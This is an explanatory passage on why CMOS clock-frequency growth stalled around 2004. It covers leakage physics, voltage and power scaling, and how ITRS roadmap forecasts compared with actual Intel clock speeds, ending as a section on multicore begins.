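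At 300 K, or 27 °C, kT/q is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 / (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 0.026 V, or 26 mV. Leakage rises tenfold when the exponent grows by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With n = 1, this happens when the threshold falls by 2.3 × 26 mV = 60 mV. With n = 1.3, the threshold must fall by about 78 mV at room temperature and 96 mV at 100 °C. Larger figures are worse because the chip needs a higher threshold to keep leakage equally low. The calculation does not involve transistor size, so shrinking a transistor does not reduce the 60 mV.

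In the example above, lowering the threshold from 0.30 V to 0.21 V would raise leakage almost ninefold in a hot chip. Shekhar Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, calculated the effect of repeated reductions in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999). He started from a 0.25 µm process with a threshold of 450 mV and leakage of 1 nanoampere (nA) per micrometre of transistor width, and assumed that in each generation the threshold would fall by 15 per cent and leakage would rise fivefold. The table compares his assumed fivefold rise with the formula's results, using his figure of 80 mV per tenfold increase in leakage at 30 °C.

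| Process | Threshold voltage | Leakage from the formula | Leakage in Borkar's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 µm | 450 mV | 1 nA/µm | 1 nA/µm |
| 0.18 µm | 383 mV | 7 nA/µm | 5 nA/µm |
| 0.13 µm | 325 mV | 36 nA/µm | 25 nA/µm |
| 0.10 µm | 276 mV | 148 nA/µm | 125 nA/µm |

The threshold voltage in this projection falls only half as fast as the ideal scaling rules require. If it fell by the ideal 30 per cent per generation, it would reach 154 mV at 0.10 µm, and leakage would grow about 5,000-fold. Even with the slower fall, total leakage power for a chip of fixed size grows about fivefold per generation, after accounting for a 50 per cent increase in total transistor width and a 30 per cent drop in supply voltage.

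The lower limit on threshold voltage is gradual. Designers can accept more leakage in return for a lower supply voltage until the extra leakage outweighs the saving in switching power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) puts the best balance at a leakage power of about 30 per cent of switching power, though anything from 20 to 100 per cent changes total energy by less than 10 per cent. For an inverter in a 90 nm process at 80 °C, the paper gives a best threshold of 182 mV with a 1 V supply, 189 mV with 0.7 V and 321 mV with 0.55 V. The best threshold therefore rises as the supply voltage falls, whereas ideal scaling requires both to fall together.

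Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) write in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that high-performance chips had reached this balance by the 90 nm generation, at a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2 V. Lowering both voltages further in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance.

Manufacturing variation further raises the practical minimum voltage. In 2006, leakage typically varied by a factor of ten, equivalent to a difference of about 100 mV in threshold voltage. Designers had to keep the leakiest chips within the power limit and still reach the target speed on the slowest ones. Dennard and colleagues calculated that a chip without this variation could run at the same speed with half the energy per operation. Low supply voltages also made on-chip memory cells unstable, because random differences between their very small transistors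 mattered more.

### Gate insulators a few atoms thick

The gate acts on the barrier through an insulating layer. Manufacturers had to thin this layer in step with the transistor's length so that the gate kept control. The layer was 100 nm thick in the commercial transistor that Robert Dennard's group started from in 1974. By 2006 manufacturers had thinned it about a hundredfold, and Kogge gives a thickness of about four atomic layers.

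Electrons can pass through an insulator this thin even without the energy to go over the barrier, a quantum effect called tunnelling. The resulting current grows steeply as the insulator gets thinner. Raising the threshold voltage does not stop this current, which adds to the leakage between the transistor's contacts. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that thinning the insulator had ended unless a new material succeeded.

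### Supply voltage and chip power from 1990 to 2010

Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 V from the 2 µm generation of the early 1980s until the mid-1990s. After that, according to Horowitz and colleagues, it scaled at 10 V per micrometre of feature size down to 130 nm. The table compares the actual voltages with those the ideal rule would give, starting from 5 V at 2 µm. The last two actual voltages are roadmap figures for 2005 and 2010 from Kogge, matched here to the processes of those years.

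| Process | Approximate year | Actual supply voltage | Ideal supply voltage | Switching energy relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 µm | early 1980s | 5 V | 5 V | 1× |
| 0.5 µm | mid-1990s | 5 V or 3.3 V | 1.25 V | 16× or 7× |
| 0.25 µm | 1997 | 2.5 V | 0.63 V | 16× |
| 0.18 µm | 1999 | 1.8 V | 0.45 V | 16× |
| 0.13 µm | 2002 | 1.3 V | 0.33 V | 16× |
| 90 nm | 2005 | 1.1 V | 0.23 V | 24× |
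| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.0 V | 0.08 V | 156× |

The last column shows the effect of voltage alone and leaves out changes in capacitance. An ideal supply of 0.08 V (80 mV) at 32 nm would barely exceed the 60 mV needed for a tenfold change in current, so the scaling rules could not have held that far. According to the National Research Council, logic circuits need an on-current around 10,000 times the off-current. Reaching that ratio takes at least 240 mV with a perfect gate and about 400 mV with a real transistor.

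Sources differ on how fast voltage fell in the 1990s. In *CPU DB*, which describes a database of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found that voltage fell roughly with the square root of feature size between 0.6 µm and 0.13 µm. Under the rule of 10 V per micrometre, it fell in direct proportion to feature size. The difference comes mainly from the starting point. A fall from 3.3 V at 0.6 µm to 1.3 V at 0.13 µm is close to the square-root trend, while a fall to the same point from 5 V at 0.5 µm is proportional. Dennard and colleagues also found a square-root trend over the longer history. A forecaster who looked only at the years after 1995 could easily have mistaken a catch-up after a long delay for normal scaling.

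Chip power rose from 16 W for the first Pentium in 1993 to 115 W for the fastest Pentium 4 in 2004. Danowitz and colleagues calculated that power density grew more than 32-fold between Intel's 386 in 1985 and the chips of 2005. Over roughly the same period, features became 16 times smaller, voltage fell to a quarter and clock frequency rose 200-fold. By the power formula, these changes should have raised power density 200-fold (16 × 200 / 4²). Danowitz and colleagues attribute the smaller actual increase to better circuits and designs, including ones that turn off the clock in idle parts of the chip. By 2012 those savings had stopped growing.

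Once the supply voltage nearly stopped falling, each 1.4-fold shrink raised power per area by the same factor at a fixed clock frequency, and nearly doubled it if the clock frequency also rose. The table applies this to a 115 W chip that stays the same size and uses the freed space for more circuits of the same kind.

| | Clock × 1.4 per generation | Clock fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 115 W | 115 W |
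| After one generation | 225 W | 161 W |
| After two generations | 442 W | 225 W |

If the clock keeps rising, the second shrink brings power to almost four times its starting level, the same factor Dennard and colleagues projected for two generations at constant voltage. Holding the clock fixed still left chips producing too much heat, so manufacturers also had to lower the voltage slightly or keep more circuits idle.

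Better cooling had handled the earlier increases in heat. The National Research Council found no processor above about 130 W in its data through 2010, and noted that even approaching that figure required massive heat sinks and local fans. A bigger cooler could have allowed one or two more increases, but the heat would have kept growing by the same factor with every generation. Most buyers also wanted a machine small enough for a desk or a lap.

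### Warnings from 1974 to 1999

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues set out the scaling rules in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), where they also reported an exception. They built transistors of two sizes whose dimensions and voltages differed by a factor of five. Most of the electrical behaviour, including the threshold voltage, scaled as they had predicted. But below the threshold voltage, current fell equally steeply with decreasing voltage in both sizes. For devices at room temperature and above, they wrote, "one must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired".

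They considered lowering the temperature by the same factor as the voltage. This would restore the scaling, but electrons also move more easily through cold silicon, so the rule for current would fail. Their immediate concern was memory chips, which store data as small charges that can leak away. Leakage was not yet a problem for processors because the threshold voltage of the larger transistor was about 2 V.

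Two decades later, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) published guidelines for the next ten years of processor manufacturing. They expected supply voltage to fall from 2.5 V at 0.25 µm to 1 V below 0.1 µm, which was close to what happened. They also warned that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply would substantially increase standby power, the power a chip draws while idle, relative to active power. In their highest-speed scenario, power density rose fourfold. A second scenario traded some speed for much lower power and stayed close to the ideal scaling rules.

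In 1999 Borkar used trends in Intel's chips to project the power and current that future chips would need, leaving out leakage. With each generation, clock frequency doubled, supply voltage fell by 30 per cent, chip area grew by 25 per cent and the capacitance switched per unit of area grew by 30 to 35 per cent. Power would rise from 100 W in 1999 to about 2,000 W in 2010, or to about 10,000 W if voltage stopped falling. Even with falling voltage, current would rise from 100 A to about 3,000 A.

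Borkar's four growth rates multiply to about 1.6 per generation, which gives 700 to 1,100 W after four or five generations, less than the figure on his chart. Either would have been too much heat to remove from a desktop computer, so at least one of the trends had to end. Borkar proposed limiting chip size. A chip 15 mm square would stay near 100 W and one 22 mm square near 200 W, which he considered realistic.

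He correctly predicted how much power later chips would use, but was wrong about how manufacturers would reach that level. He called for supply voltage to keep falling, and for threshold voltage to fall with it where performance required, although he expected leakage to become a significant part of total power. He knew the relevant limits in 1999, but he misjudged which trend would stop and did not propose an end to clock growth.

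### How a known limit came as a surprise

Manufacturers postponed the leakage problem by keeping voltage above the ideal. If they had followed the scaling rules from 5 V at 2 µm, the supply voltage would have fallen to 0.63 V by the 0.25 µm generation of 1997, well below the 1 V or so at which it later levelled off. Higher voltages also made gates faster and less sensitive to electrical noise. They produced more heat, but this was manageable as long as chips used only a few tens of watts.

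Leakage gave little warning because it grew exponentially from an extremely low starting point. Threshold voltages were once around 800 mV, according to the National Research Council. If leakage rises tenfold for every 100 mV cut in threshold voltage, lowering the threshold from 800 to 400 mV raised it 10,000-fold, yet this had no noticeable effect on chip power. If leakage then started at 0.1 per cent of switching power and grew fivefold per generation, it would reach 0.5 per cent after one generation, 2.5 per cent after two, 12.5 per cent after three and 62 per cent after four. The increase would not stand out in total power until the third and fourth generations.

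Engineers had also solved power problems before. In the 1980s they moved from older circuit types to CMOS, which uses significant power only when a circuit switches. The National Research Council estimates that this cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, the slides from a 2005 Hot Chips conference talk, lists the successive changes of technology, with voltage scaling as the remedy of the 1990s. Another slide is headed "Power challenges are neither new nor fundamental".

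That optimism had been justified before, but in 2004 no replacement for CMOS was ready. According to TechSpot, Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, compared the situation with the earlier move to CMOS and said that the industry now lacked a mature alternative. *IBM technologist claims semiconductor scaling dead* (Spinner, 2004) quotes him as saying that scaling failed between 130 and 90 nm: "Things stopped working and nobody seemed to notice."

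He had been making a similar argument since at least January of that year. Clendenin (2004), in *Innovation to drive chip performance curve*, reports that chip designers and process engineers who heard it in Taiwan reacted calmly. In August, IBM's *Why Hot Chips Are No Longer “COOL”* (2004) showed leakage power overtaking active power beyond the 90 nm generation. Stopping a chip's clock would therefore no longer save much power, and software would have to disconnect unused circuits completely.

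By 2006 designers had adjusted their expectations. In the talk *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, AMD engineer Naffziger concluded that manufacturing was unlikely to be the main source of future processor performance. In the talk's power figures, an AMD processor drew about 95 W at 2.6 GHz and 1.40 V, and about 32 W at 1 GHz and 1.10 V. By the formula for switching power, the lower setting should have needed only 23 W. Leakage probably explains much of the difference, since it continues however slowly the clock runs.

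### What later transistors recovered

New materials for the gate and its insulator solved the tunnelling problem. Intel and IBM announced them separately in January 2007, and experts called the change the most dramatic overhaul of transistor technology since the 1960s, according to MCPmag's *Intel, IBM Reveal Computer Chip Breakthrough* (2007). The new insulators are called high-k materials, after the symbol for the constant that describes how strongly an electric field acts through them. A thicker layer of high-k material gives the gate as much control as a thinner layer of silicon dioxide, and fewer electrons tunnel through it. This allowed transistors to keep shrinking but did not change the 60 mV limit.

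Later designs changed the shape of the transistor. In a FinFET, which Intel first sold in processors in 2012, the channel that carries the current is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the nanosheet transistors that followed, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Both designs give the gate better control and bring n closer to 1. They can also work with few or no added impurity atoms in the channel, which reduces the variation in threshold voltage caused by the random placement of those atoms.

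Better gate control is itself a one-time gain, because n cannot fall below 1 in a transistor of this kind. Lowering n from 1.3 to 1 would let a 300 mV threshold drop to 231 mV without increasing leakage. If the supply voltage fell in proportion, switching energy would fall by a factor of 1.3², or 1.7, which is less than the factor of 2 that one ideal generation of voltage scaling used to bring.

Further shrinks would soon use up even that gain, without any rise in clock frequency. At a fixed clock, each full shrink raises power density by a factor of 1.4, and to offset this, voltage must fall by a factor of the square root of 1.4, or about 1.18. A total voltage reduction by a factor of 1.3 therefore covers about one and a half generations. For the clock to rise by a factor of 1.4 per generation at constant power density, voltage would have to fall by a factor of 1.4 each time.

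Industry roadmap projections from 2013, listed by Kogge, have supply voltage falling only from 1.0 V in 2010 to 0.7 V in 2024, about the reduction that ideal scaling would give in one generation. Circuits can run at lower voltages, but more slowly, so a chip designed for the highest clock needs the higher voltage. AMD's 2026 server family uses nanosheet transistors, and its 96-core EPYC 9686F reaches 5.0 GHz, compared with 5.7 GHz for the company's 2024 desktop chip, which uses FinFETs. The two chips serve different markets, so the gap does not mean that nanosheets are slower, but it suggests that AMD used them mainly to run more cores within a power limit.

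New channel materials would not remove the limit either. In a comparison cited by the National Research Council, the best transistor made from exotic materials was only about twice as good as silicon at the same power. Transistors made from nanotubes, nanowires or graphene also control current with an energy barrier, so they face the same thermal limit. Cooling the chip to the temperature of liquid nitrogen reduces the 60 mV to about 15 mV, but in ordinary computers refrigeration usually costs far more than it saves.

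A device without a thermal barrier could in principle switch at a much lower voltage. Transistors that switch by tunnelling don't rely on the exponential tail of high-energy electrons, but they tend to carry too little current to be fast. Tiny mechanical relays might work at a few tenths of a volt, but their contacts can stick, and the relays take around a nanosecond to move, which is a full clock cycle at 1 GHz. In 2011 the National Research Council expected any such technology to need at least a decade to reach mass production, and by late 2026 none had replaced CMOS in mainstream processors.

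## Comparing roadmaps and forecasts with what happened

The engineers who understood leakage and heat also published forecasts of clock frequency, which can now be compared with the chips that followed. The fullest series is in the ITRS, published in a new edition every odd-numbered year with a smaller update in between. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States volunteered, more than half of them from chipmakers. Suppliers and research funders planned around the ITRS tables, which included a row for the highest clock frequency on a chip.

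### The clock forecasts by edition

The 2001 row below comes from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), and the 2007 row comes from ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007). The other two forecast rows are calculations. The row for the 2003 and 2005 editions raises every clock in the 2001 forecast by a third, because those editions allowed 12 FO4 delays per cycle instead of 16. It assumes transistor speeds stay as planned in 2001. The 2011 row applies 4 per cent annual growth to Intel's actual 2013 clock. The last row gives the highest rated speed of Intel's desktop flagship, which is a boost clock from 2010 onwards.

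| Edition | Growth per year | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 32% to 2005, then 17% | 4.0 GHz | 6.7 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 19.3 GHz | 28.8 GHz | – |
| 2003 and 2005 (calculated) | about 17% | – | 9.0 GHz | 15.3 GHz | 25.8 GHz | 38.3 GHz | – |
| 2007 | 8% | – | 4.7 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 7.3 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 14.3 GHz |
| 2011 (calculated) | 4% | – | – | – | 3.9 GHz | 4.4 GHz | 5.6 GHz |
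| Intel desktop flagship | – | 3.8 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 4.2 GHz | 5.8 GHz |

The 2001 forecast was 3.2 times too high for 2010 and 6.8 times too high for 2016. IBM's mainframe processors, which ran faster than any desktop chip, reached only about a third of the roadmap's figure for 2012. In 2003, a year before clocks stalled, the roadmap loosened its limit on logic per cycle, which made its forecasts less accurate. The 2007 edition halved the growth rate but started from 4.7 GHz in a year when Intel's new flagships ran at about 3 GHz. Only the 4 per cent rate matched later chips, and when the roadmap adopted it, clocks had been nearly flat for seven years.

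For its first three years, however, the 2001 forecast did very well. Its figure for 2002 was 2.3 GHz, and Intel reached 3.06 GHz. Its figure for 2003 was 3.1 GHz, and Intel reached 3.2 GHz. At the end of 2004 the forecast was only 5 per cent too high. The previous edition, from 1999, had also done well. According to Design & Reuse (2001), it forecast 2.1 GHz processors for 2001, and manufacturers were approaching that speed. Forecasters who judged the roadmap by its recent record would therefore have trusted it most just before it failed.

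### What the 2001 edition got right

*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (ITRS, 2001) explains the basis for the roadmap's clock figures. Clock frequency had doubled with each process generation, with a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from less logic per cycle. The document gives 32 FO4 delays per cycle at 180 nm and 26 at 130 nm, and predicts that the reductions in logic per cycle will end.

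They gave three reasons. A chip cannot generate a clean clock pulse with a period shorter than 6 to 8 FO4 delays. The latch at the end of each pipeline stage takes up 1 to 3 FO4 delays of every cycle. And a processor needs about 14 to 16 FO4 delays to read its first-level cache or add two 64-bit numbers. They therefore assumed the cycle would shrink to 16 FO4 delays by the 90 nm generation and stay there. After that, clock frequency would rise only as fast as transistor speed, unless someone found new circuits or designs.

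This prediction was correct and well timed. In Intel's 90 nm Pentium 4 of 2004, a deeper pipeline failed to deliver a higher clock. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the working group responsible for the clock model, had written on a lecture slide in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002): "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node". His slides also describe both speed and power as control knobs that were "running out".

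Yet the 2001 edition forecast higher long-range clock frequencies than the 1999 edition, even though only the 1999 edition assumed that logic per cycle would keep falling. The 1999 edition forecast 10 GHz for 2011. Interpolating between the 2001 edition's figures for 2010 and 2013 gives 13.7 GHz. In the 2001 edition, the authors expected transistors to shrink and speed up sooner, which more than made up for the growth they no longer expected from reducing logic per cycle.

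### The transistor speeds behind the forecast

Kahng's slides list the transistor targets that went with the 2001 clock table, so the forecast can be recomputed. The roadmap measured a transistor's switching time as capacitance times voltage divided by current (CV/I), and took one FO4 delay as about 14 times that. The switching-time target for 2010 was 0.39 ps. That gives an FO4 delay of 5.5 ps, a cycle of 16 FO4 delays lasting 87 ps, and a clock frequency of 11.4 GHz, close to the published 11.5 GHz.

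The table repeats this calculation in reverse for other years and adds two of the transistor targets. The last column is the ratio of a transistor's current when on to its current when off.

| Year | Forecast clock | CV/I | FO4 delays per cycle | Threshold voltage | On-current ÷ off-current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 1.63 ps | 26 | 190 mV | 93,000 |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 0.99 ps | 18 | 120 mV | 9,500 |
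| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 0.66 ps | 16 | 50 mV | 1,100 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 0.39 ps | 16 | 21 mV | 420 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 0.23 ps | 16 | 3 mV | 210 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 0.16 ps | 16 | 3 mV | 150 |

From 2005 onwards, the clock forecast adds no information to the transistor targets. The targets required threshold voltage to fall almost to zero, despite the 60 mV limit. In 2004, the year clocks stalled, the targets' ratio of on-current to off-current drops below the roughly 10,000 that logic needs, and by 2016 it is more than 60 times too low.

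Under the roadmap, only part of a chip would use such leaky transistors. Kahng's slides propose using them where speed mattered most, with slower, less leaky ones elsewhere, and switching off idle parts of the chip. Designers adopted both methods, but these could only reduce the problem, because the fastest parts of a processor are also among its busiest and hottest.

The target for transistor speed was also an extrapolation. Kahng gives it as an increase of about 17 per cent a year, the "historical rate". The 2001 edition acknowledged that device engineers had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, which led to high leakage and extremely thin gate insulators. The clock forecast therefore depended on transistor speeds that the engineers had chosen to keep up with past clocks. The working groups had passed the old trend from one to another and back, so the forecast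 was only partly a model of causes.

### Power warnings by edition

The same 2001 document warned that processors built with existing circuits and designs would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by 2016, which should have changed the clock forecast. To stay within those limits, chips would need less logic, or logic that switched less often. The document was inconsistent about the limit. One chapter projected that air cooling would reach 50 watts per square centimetre, or about 155 W for the largest processor in the model, while the summary tables allowed 288 W. A 20-fold excess means at least 3,100 W with the 155 W limit and 5,800 W with the 288 W limit.

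A reader could have used the power warning to correct the clock forecast of 28.8 GHz. If power falls in proportion to frequency, removing a 20-fold excess in power by lowering the clock alone reduces the forecast to 1.4 GHz. If designers can also lower the voltage with the clock, power falls with the cube of frequency, and the forecast drops only to 10.6 GHz. This range is crude, since leakage does not fall with the clock and designers had other ways to save power, but it includes the 4.2 GHz that Intel's flagship reached in 2016, far below the published forecast.

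The warning was much weaker two years later in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition System Drivers* (2003), where the excess had fallen from more than 20-fold to nearly fourfold. The 2003 edition also raised the cooling expected by the end of the roadmap from 50 to 200 watts per square centimetre. That fourfold increase may explain most of the change, in which case the projected chips were not much cooler than before.

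The 2003 edition added heat to its reasons for not making pipelines much deeper. But it also lowered the minimum clock cycle from 16 FO4 delays to 12, on the grounds that recent circuits and designs had made shorter cycles possible, and it still projected that clock speeds would rise with transistor speed after that. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) kept the 12-FO4 minimum and the nearly fourfold excess, even though Intel's fastest clock had not risen since 2004.

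Power did not directly limit the clock forecast until the 2007 edition. That edition kept the target of 17 per cent a year for transistor speed but cut forecast clock growth to 8 per cent a year, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 W per chip. It also forecast a supply voltage of 0.8 V for high-performance chips in 2016, up from 0.4 V in the 2001 edition. Doubling the voltage quadruples the switching energy for the same capacitance.

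Kahng recalls in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that to fit even 8 per cent growth within a fixed power limit, the group had to assume a "magic" 5 per cent annual cut in how often circuits switched. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) gives this cut as 15 per cent per process generation, to come from better design and more use of existing power-saving techniques. While working on the 2009 to 2011 editions, device engineers found that even a reduced target of 13 per cent a year for transistor speed would cause too much leakage. The likely growth rate for clocks then fell to 4 per cent a year from 2013.

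From 2007 onwards, each revision moved the forecast closer to the clock frequencies of existing chips, too late to serve as an early warning. The useful information was in the 2001 edition, but it was in a different chapter from the clock table and did not affect the table.

### Intel's public forecasts and Kurzweil's chart

Around 2000, Intel also spoke publicly of reaching 10 GHz and more. In a 2001 conference talk, Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, forecast processors of 10 to 30 GHz by about 2010. The 2001 roadmap's 11.5 GHz is near the bottom of that range. In the same talk, he warned that chips could not keep getting hotter at the current rate. The two statements are consistent if the forecast assumed that engineers would solve the heat problem, as they had solved earlier ones.

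The condition was left out when the numbers reached a wider public. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which argues that computing improves exponentially, includes a chart called *Microprocessor Clock Speed*. According to its source note, the points up to 1999 come from a study of computer prices and those from 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 update. The note uses the word "data" for both. The chart therefore shows industry targets for 15 of its 40 years. Most of those years were still in the future when the book came out, and Intel's clock speeds had stopped rising by then.

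### Forecasts or targets

Sebastian Nickel investigated the roadmap's record for Luke Muehlhauser, who was writing about forecasting methods. Nickel noticed that the clock and voltage figures became far more pessimistic in 2007, and that the roadmap first listed maximum power as a separate limit on frequency that year. He found this puzzling, because the leakage problem had been in textbooks for years. He emailed people in the industry to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or had set ambitious targets until missing them was inevitable.

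Most of those who replied explained the physics, and only Robert Dennard addressed the question itself. He said he could not comment on how much had been wishful thinking, but that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. He thought Texas Instruments had quit too early. Nickel concluded that whether a bet is sensible depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. A chipmaker that prepares for faster transistors and does not get them loses some research money, while one that stops preparing may lose its place in the industry.

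There is good evidence that the figures were targets. The 2001 edition described the roadmap as a challenge and asked what the industry would have to develop to stay on its historical trends. It marked in red the requirements that had no known manufacturing solution, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to assume that every number was on its way to production. It also described the central tables as a "top-down business incentive" for working groups that tended to become conservative. The previous year's update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, had used the most optimistic of three scenarios for how fast features would shrink.

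According to Kahng's 2013 account, product frequencies were "already visibly flattening" when the group revised the clock model in 2007. The members considered a forecast of no growth but rejected it because they feared it would stall work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. The published 8 per cent was therefore deliberately higher than the trend they could see.

But the roadmap was also presented as a forecast. The foreword of the 2001 edition says that the document "predicts the main trends" for 15 years, and the introduction calls it a consensus on the "best current estimate" of research needs. Kahng's 2002 slides list "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the roadmapping process. If the figures had been pure targets, there would have been less reason to cut them each time real clocks fell behind.

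The numbers were therefore mainly targets, with some forecasting mixed in. This partly excuses the authors, but it makes the tables less useful for detecting the end of a trend, because a group that would not publish zero growth when it saw it could not have given early warning. The high targets also made work harder for the engineers who tried to meet them. According to Kahng, slower clock growth in 2007 allowed the device group to relax its speed target, which made leakage easier to manage.

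### Alarms that proved premature

The roadmap also included warnings about shrinking transistors that proved wrong, or at least much too early. The 1999 edition warned that a "Red Brick Wall", named after the red cells in the roadmap's tables, could block further progress under Moore's law by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003, on the grounds that the industry was shrinking transistors faster than planned and would run out of known solutions sooner.

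Transistor counts kept rising through both dates and for two decades afterwards, so the alarm in 2001 turned out to be a poor guide to whether transistors would keep shrinking. Engineers found several of the missing solutions, although some were late. The 2001 edition called for new gate insulators by around 2005 for low-power chips, and Intel launched processors with them in 2007. It forecast FinFETs or similar transistors by about 2007, and Intel first sold processors with them in 2012.

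A later warning has a similar record. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that engineers working on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS, expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024. Their claim was narrower than the headline because it concerned the spacing of gates and wires and the height of standard circuit blocks. Shrinking these together had made chips cheaper. CMOS itself had not ended by 2026, when AMD was still launching larger CMOS processors made with a newer process, but this does not show whether the older way of cutting costs had ended.

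Unlike the alarms about leakage, these concerned obstacles that new methods or materials might remove. A red cell meant that nobody yet knew how to manufacture something. The limit on the gate insulator was physical, but it applied only to silicon dioxide, which another material could replace. No change of material removes the 60 mV limit behind the leakage warnings. An engineer could have drawn this distinction in 2001 and trusted the warnings about voltage more than those about insulators or manufacturing, though one episode is too little to show how well such a rule works in general.

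### Extrapolating trends or modelling causes

Forecasters can look for similar cases or past trends and assume that the future will resemble them, or they can work out what causes a trend and whether each cause can continue. Muehlhauser used clock speed as an example where the second approach should work better, provided that the forecaster knows the subject very well. For less well understood questions, he recommended combining several comparisons with past cases and then adjusting the result for anything specific the forecaster knows.

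As a rough test, the table compares clock-speed forecasts for 2011 from different methods available by about 2001. Intel's desktop flagship reached a boost clock of 3.9 GHz in 2011. The first two rows start from the 2 GHz reached in 2001.

| Method | Forecast for 2011 | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the 40% a year of 1992 to 2000 | 58 GHz | 15 |
| Continue the long-run tenfold per decade | 20 GHz | 5.1 |
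| 2001 roadmap (interpolated) | 13.7 GHz | 3.5 |
| 1999 roadmap | 10 GHz | 2.6 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 8 FO4 delays | 6.9 GHz | 1.8 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 16 FO4 delays | 3.5 GHz | 0.9 |
| 2000 scenario "w/o innovation" | 3.4 GHz | 0.9 |

Extrapolation was less accurate than all the methods that considered causes, and its result depended heavily on which past period the forecaster chose. The 2001 roadmap had a better account of pipelines than the 1999 edition, but its error was larger because it also assumed more optimistic transistor speeds. At the same 16 FO4 delays per cycle, its projected clock frequencies were about four times those of Agarwal and colleagues.

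The last two rows were close partly by luck. Kahng's slides show the scenario without innovation, in which clocks double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. It gives 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half the frequency of chips Intel was already selling. It then grows at 12 per cent a year, several times faster than real clocks did, so it caught up with them in the early 2010s. The calculation with 16 FO4 delays understated the speed of Intel's transistors and ignored heat, two errors that happened to cancel.

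Extrapolation worked better for transistor counts. The assumption that they would double about every two years held well after 2001, despite the red brick wall forecast from detailed studies of manufacturing problems. A forecaster who extended both trends would have been right about transistor counts but wrong about clock frequency. Believing every expert warning would have reversed those results.

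The case therefore supports modelling causes only if the model includes every constraint that must hold at the same time. The roadmap included the leakage figures, the power limits and the clock model, and was written by people who knew more about all three than any outsider, but it did not combine them until 2007. An outsider could have found the contradiction in 2001 by dividing one published current by another, or by asking how a chip with a 20-fold excess of heat would run at the listed speed.

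### A scorecard of warnings

The lead times below end in 2004, when clock-frequency growth stopped. For warnings about transistor density, they end on the date stated in each warning.

| Date | Source | Stated limit | Lead time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Dennard and colleagues | Leakage does not scale with transistor size | 30 years | Right about the cause, no date given |
| 1995 | Davari and colleagues | Lower thresholds raise standby power; supply reaches about 1 V below 0.1 µm | 9 years | Right about both |
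| 1999 | Borkar | Existing trends lead to about 2,000 W by 2010 | 5 years | Right that a trend had to end, wrong about which |
| 1999 | ITRS | No known way past 100 nm by 2005 | 6 years | Wrong for transistor density |
| 2000 | Agarwal and colleagues | Little room below 16 FO4 delays; clock growth falls to 12–17% a year | 4 years | Right that growth would slow, but it fell to about 3% |
| 2001 | Gelsinger | Chips cannot keep getting hotter at the current rate | 3 years | Right, but his clock forecast was several times too high |
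| 2001 | ITRS | Shorter pipeline stages stop helping from 90 nm | 3 years | Right, including the process generation |
| 2001 | ITRS | Power exceeds package limits more than 20-fold by 2016 | 3 years | Right about the constraint, but the clock table ignored it |
| 2001 | ITRS | Red brick wall as early as 2003 | 2 years | Wrong for transistor density |
| 2003 | ITRS | Power exceeds package limits nearly fourfold | 1 year | Right about the constraint, but weaker than the 2001 warning |
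| 2004 | Meyerson (IBM) | Scaling had already failed between 130 and 90 nm | Under 1 year | Right about voltage, wrong if applied to density |
| 2017 | Merritt, on the IRDS | Traditional scaling ends by about 2024 | 7 years | Wrong for CMOS as a whole, unsettled for the narrower claim |

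## How chipmakers moved their plans from frequency to more cores

Between 1996 and 2006, processor makers shifted from making a single processor ever faster to putting two or more on each chip, a design called multicore. Researchers had argued for this eight years before heat forced Intel to accept it, and IBM was selling a dual-core server chip three years before Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4.

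### The 1996 proposal

*The Case for a Single-Chip Multiprocessor* (Olukotun, Nayfeh and colleagues at Stanford University, 1996) compared two ways of using the transistors that manufacturers would soon be able to fit on a chip. One design was a single large processor that could start six instructions per cycle, and the other had four small processors that could each start two. Both filled about 430 mm² in a 0.25 µm process. For simplicity, both ran at 500 MHz, although the researchers expected the small processors to reach higher clock speeds.

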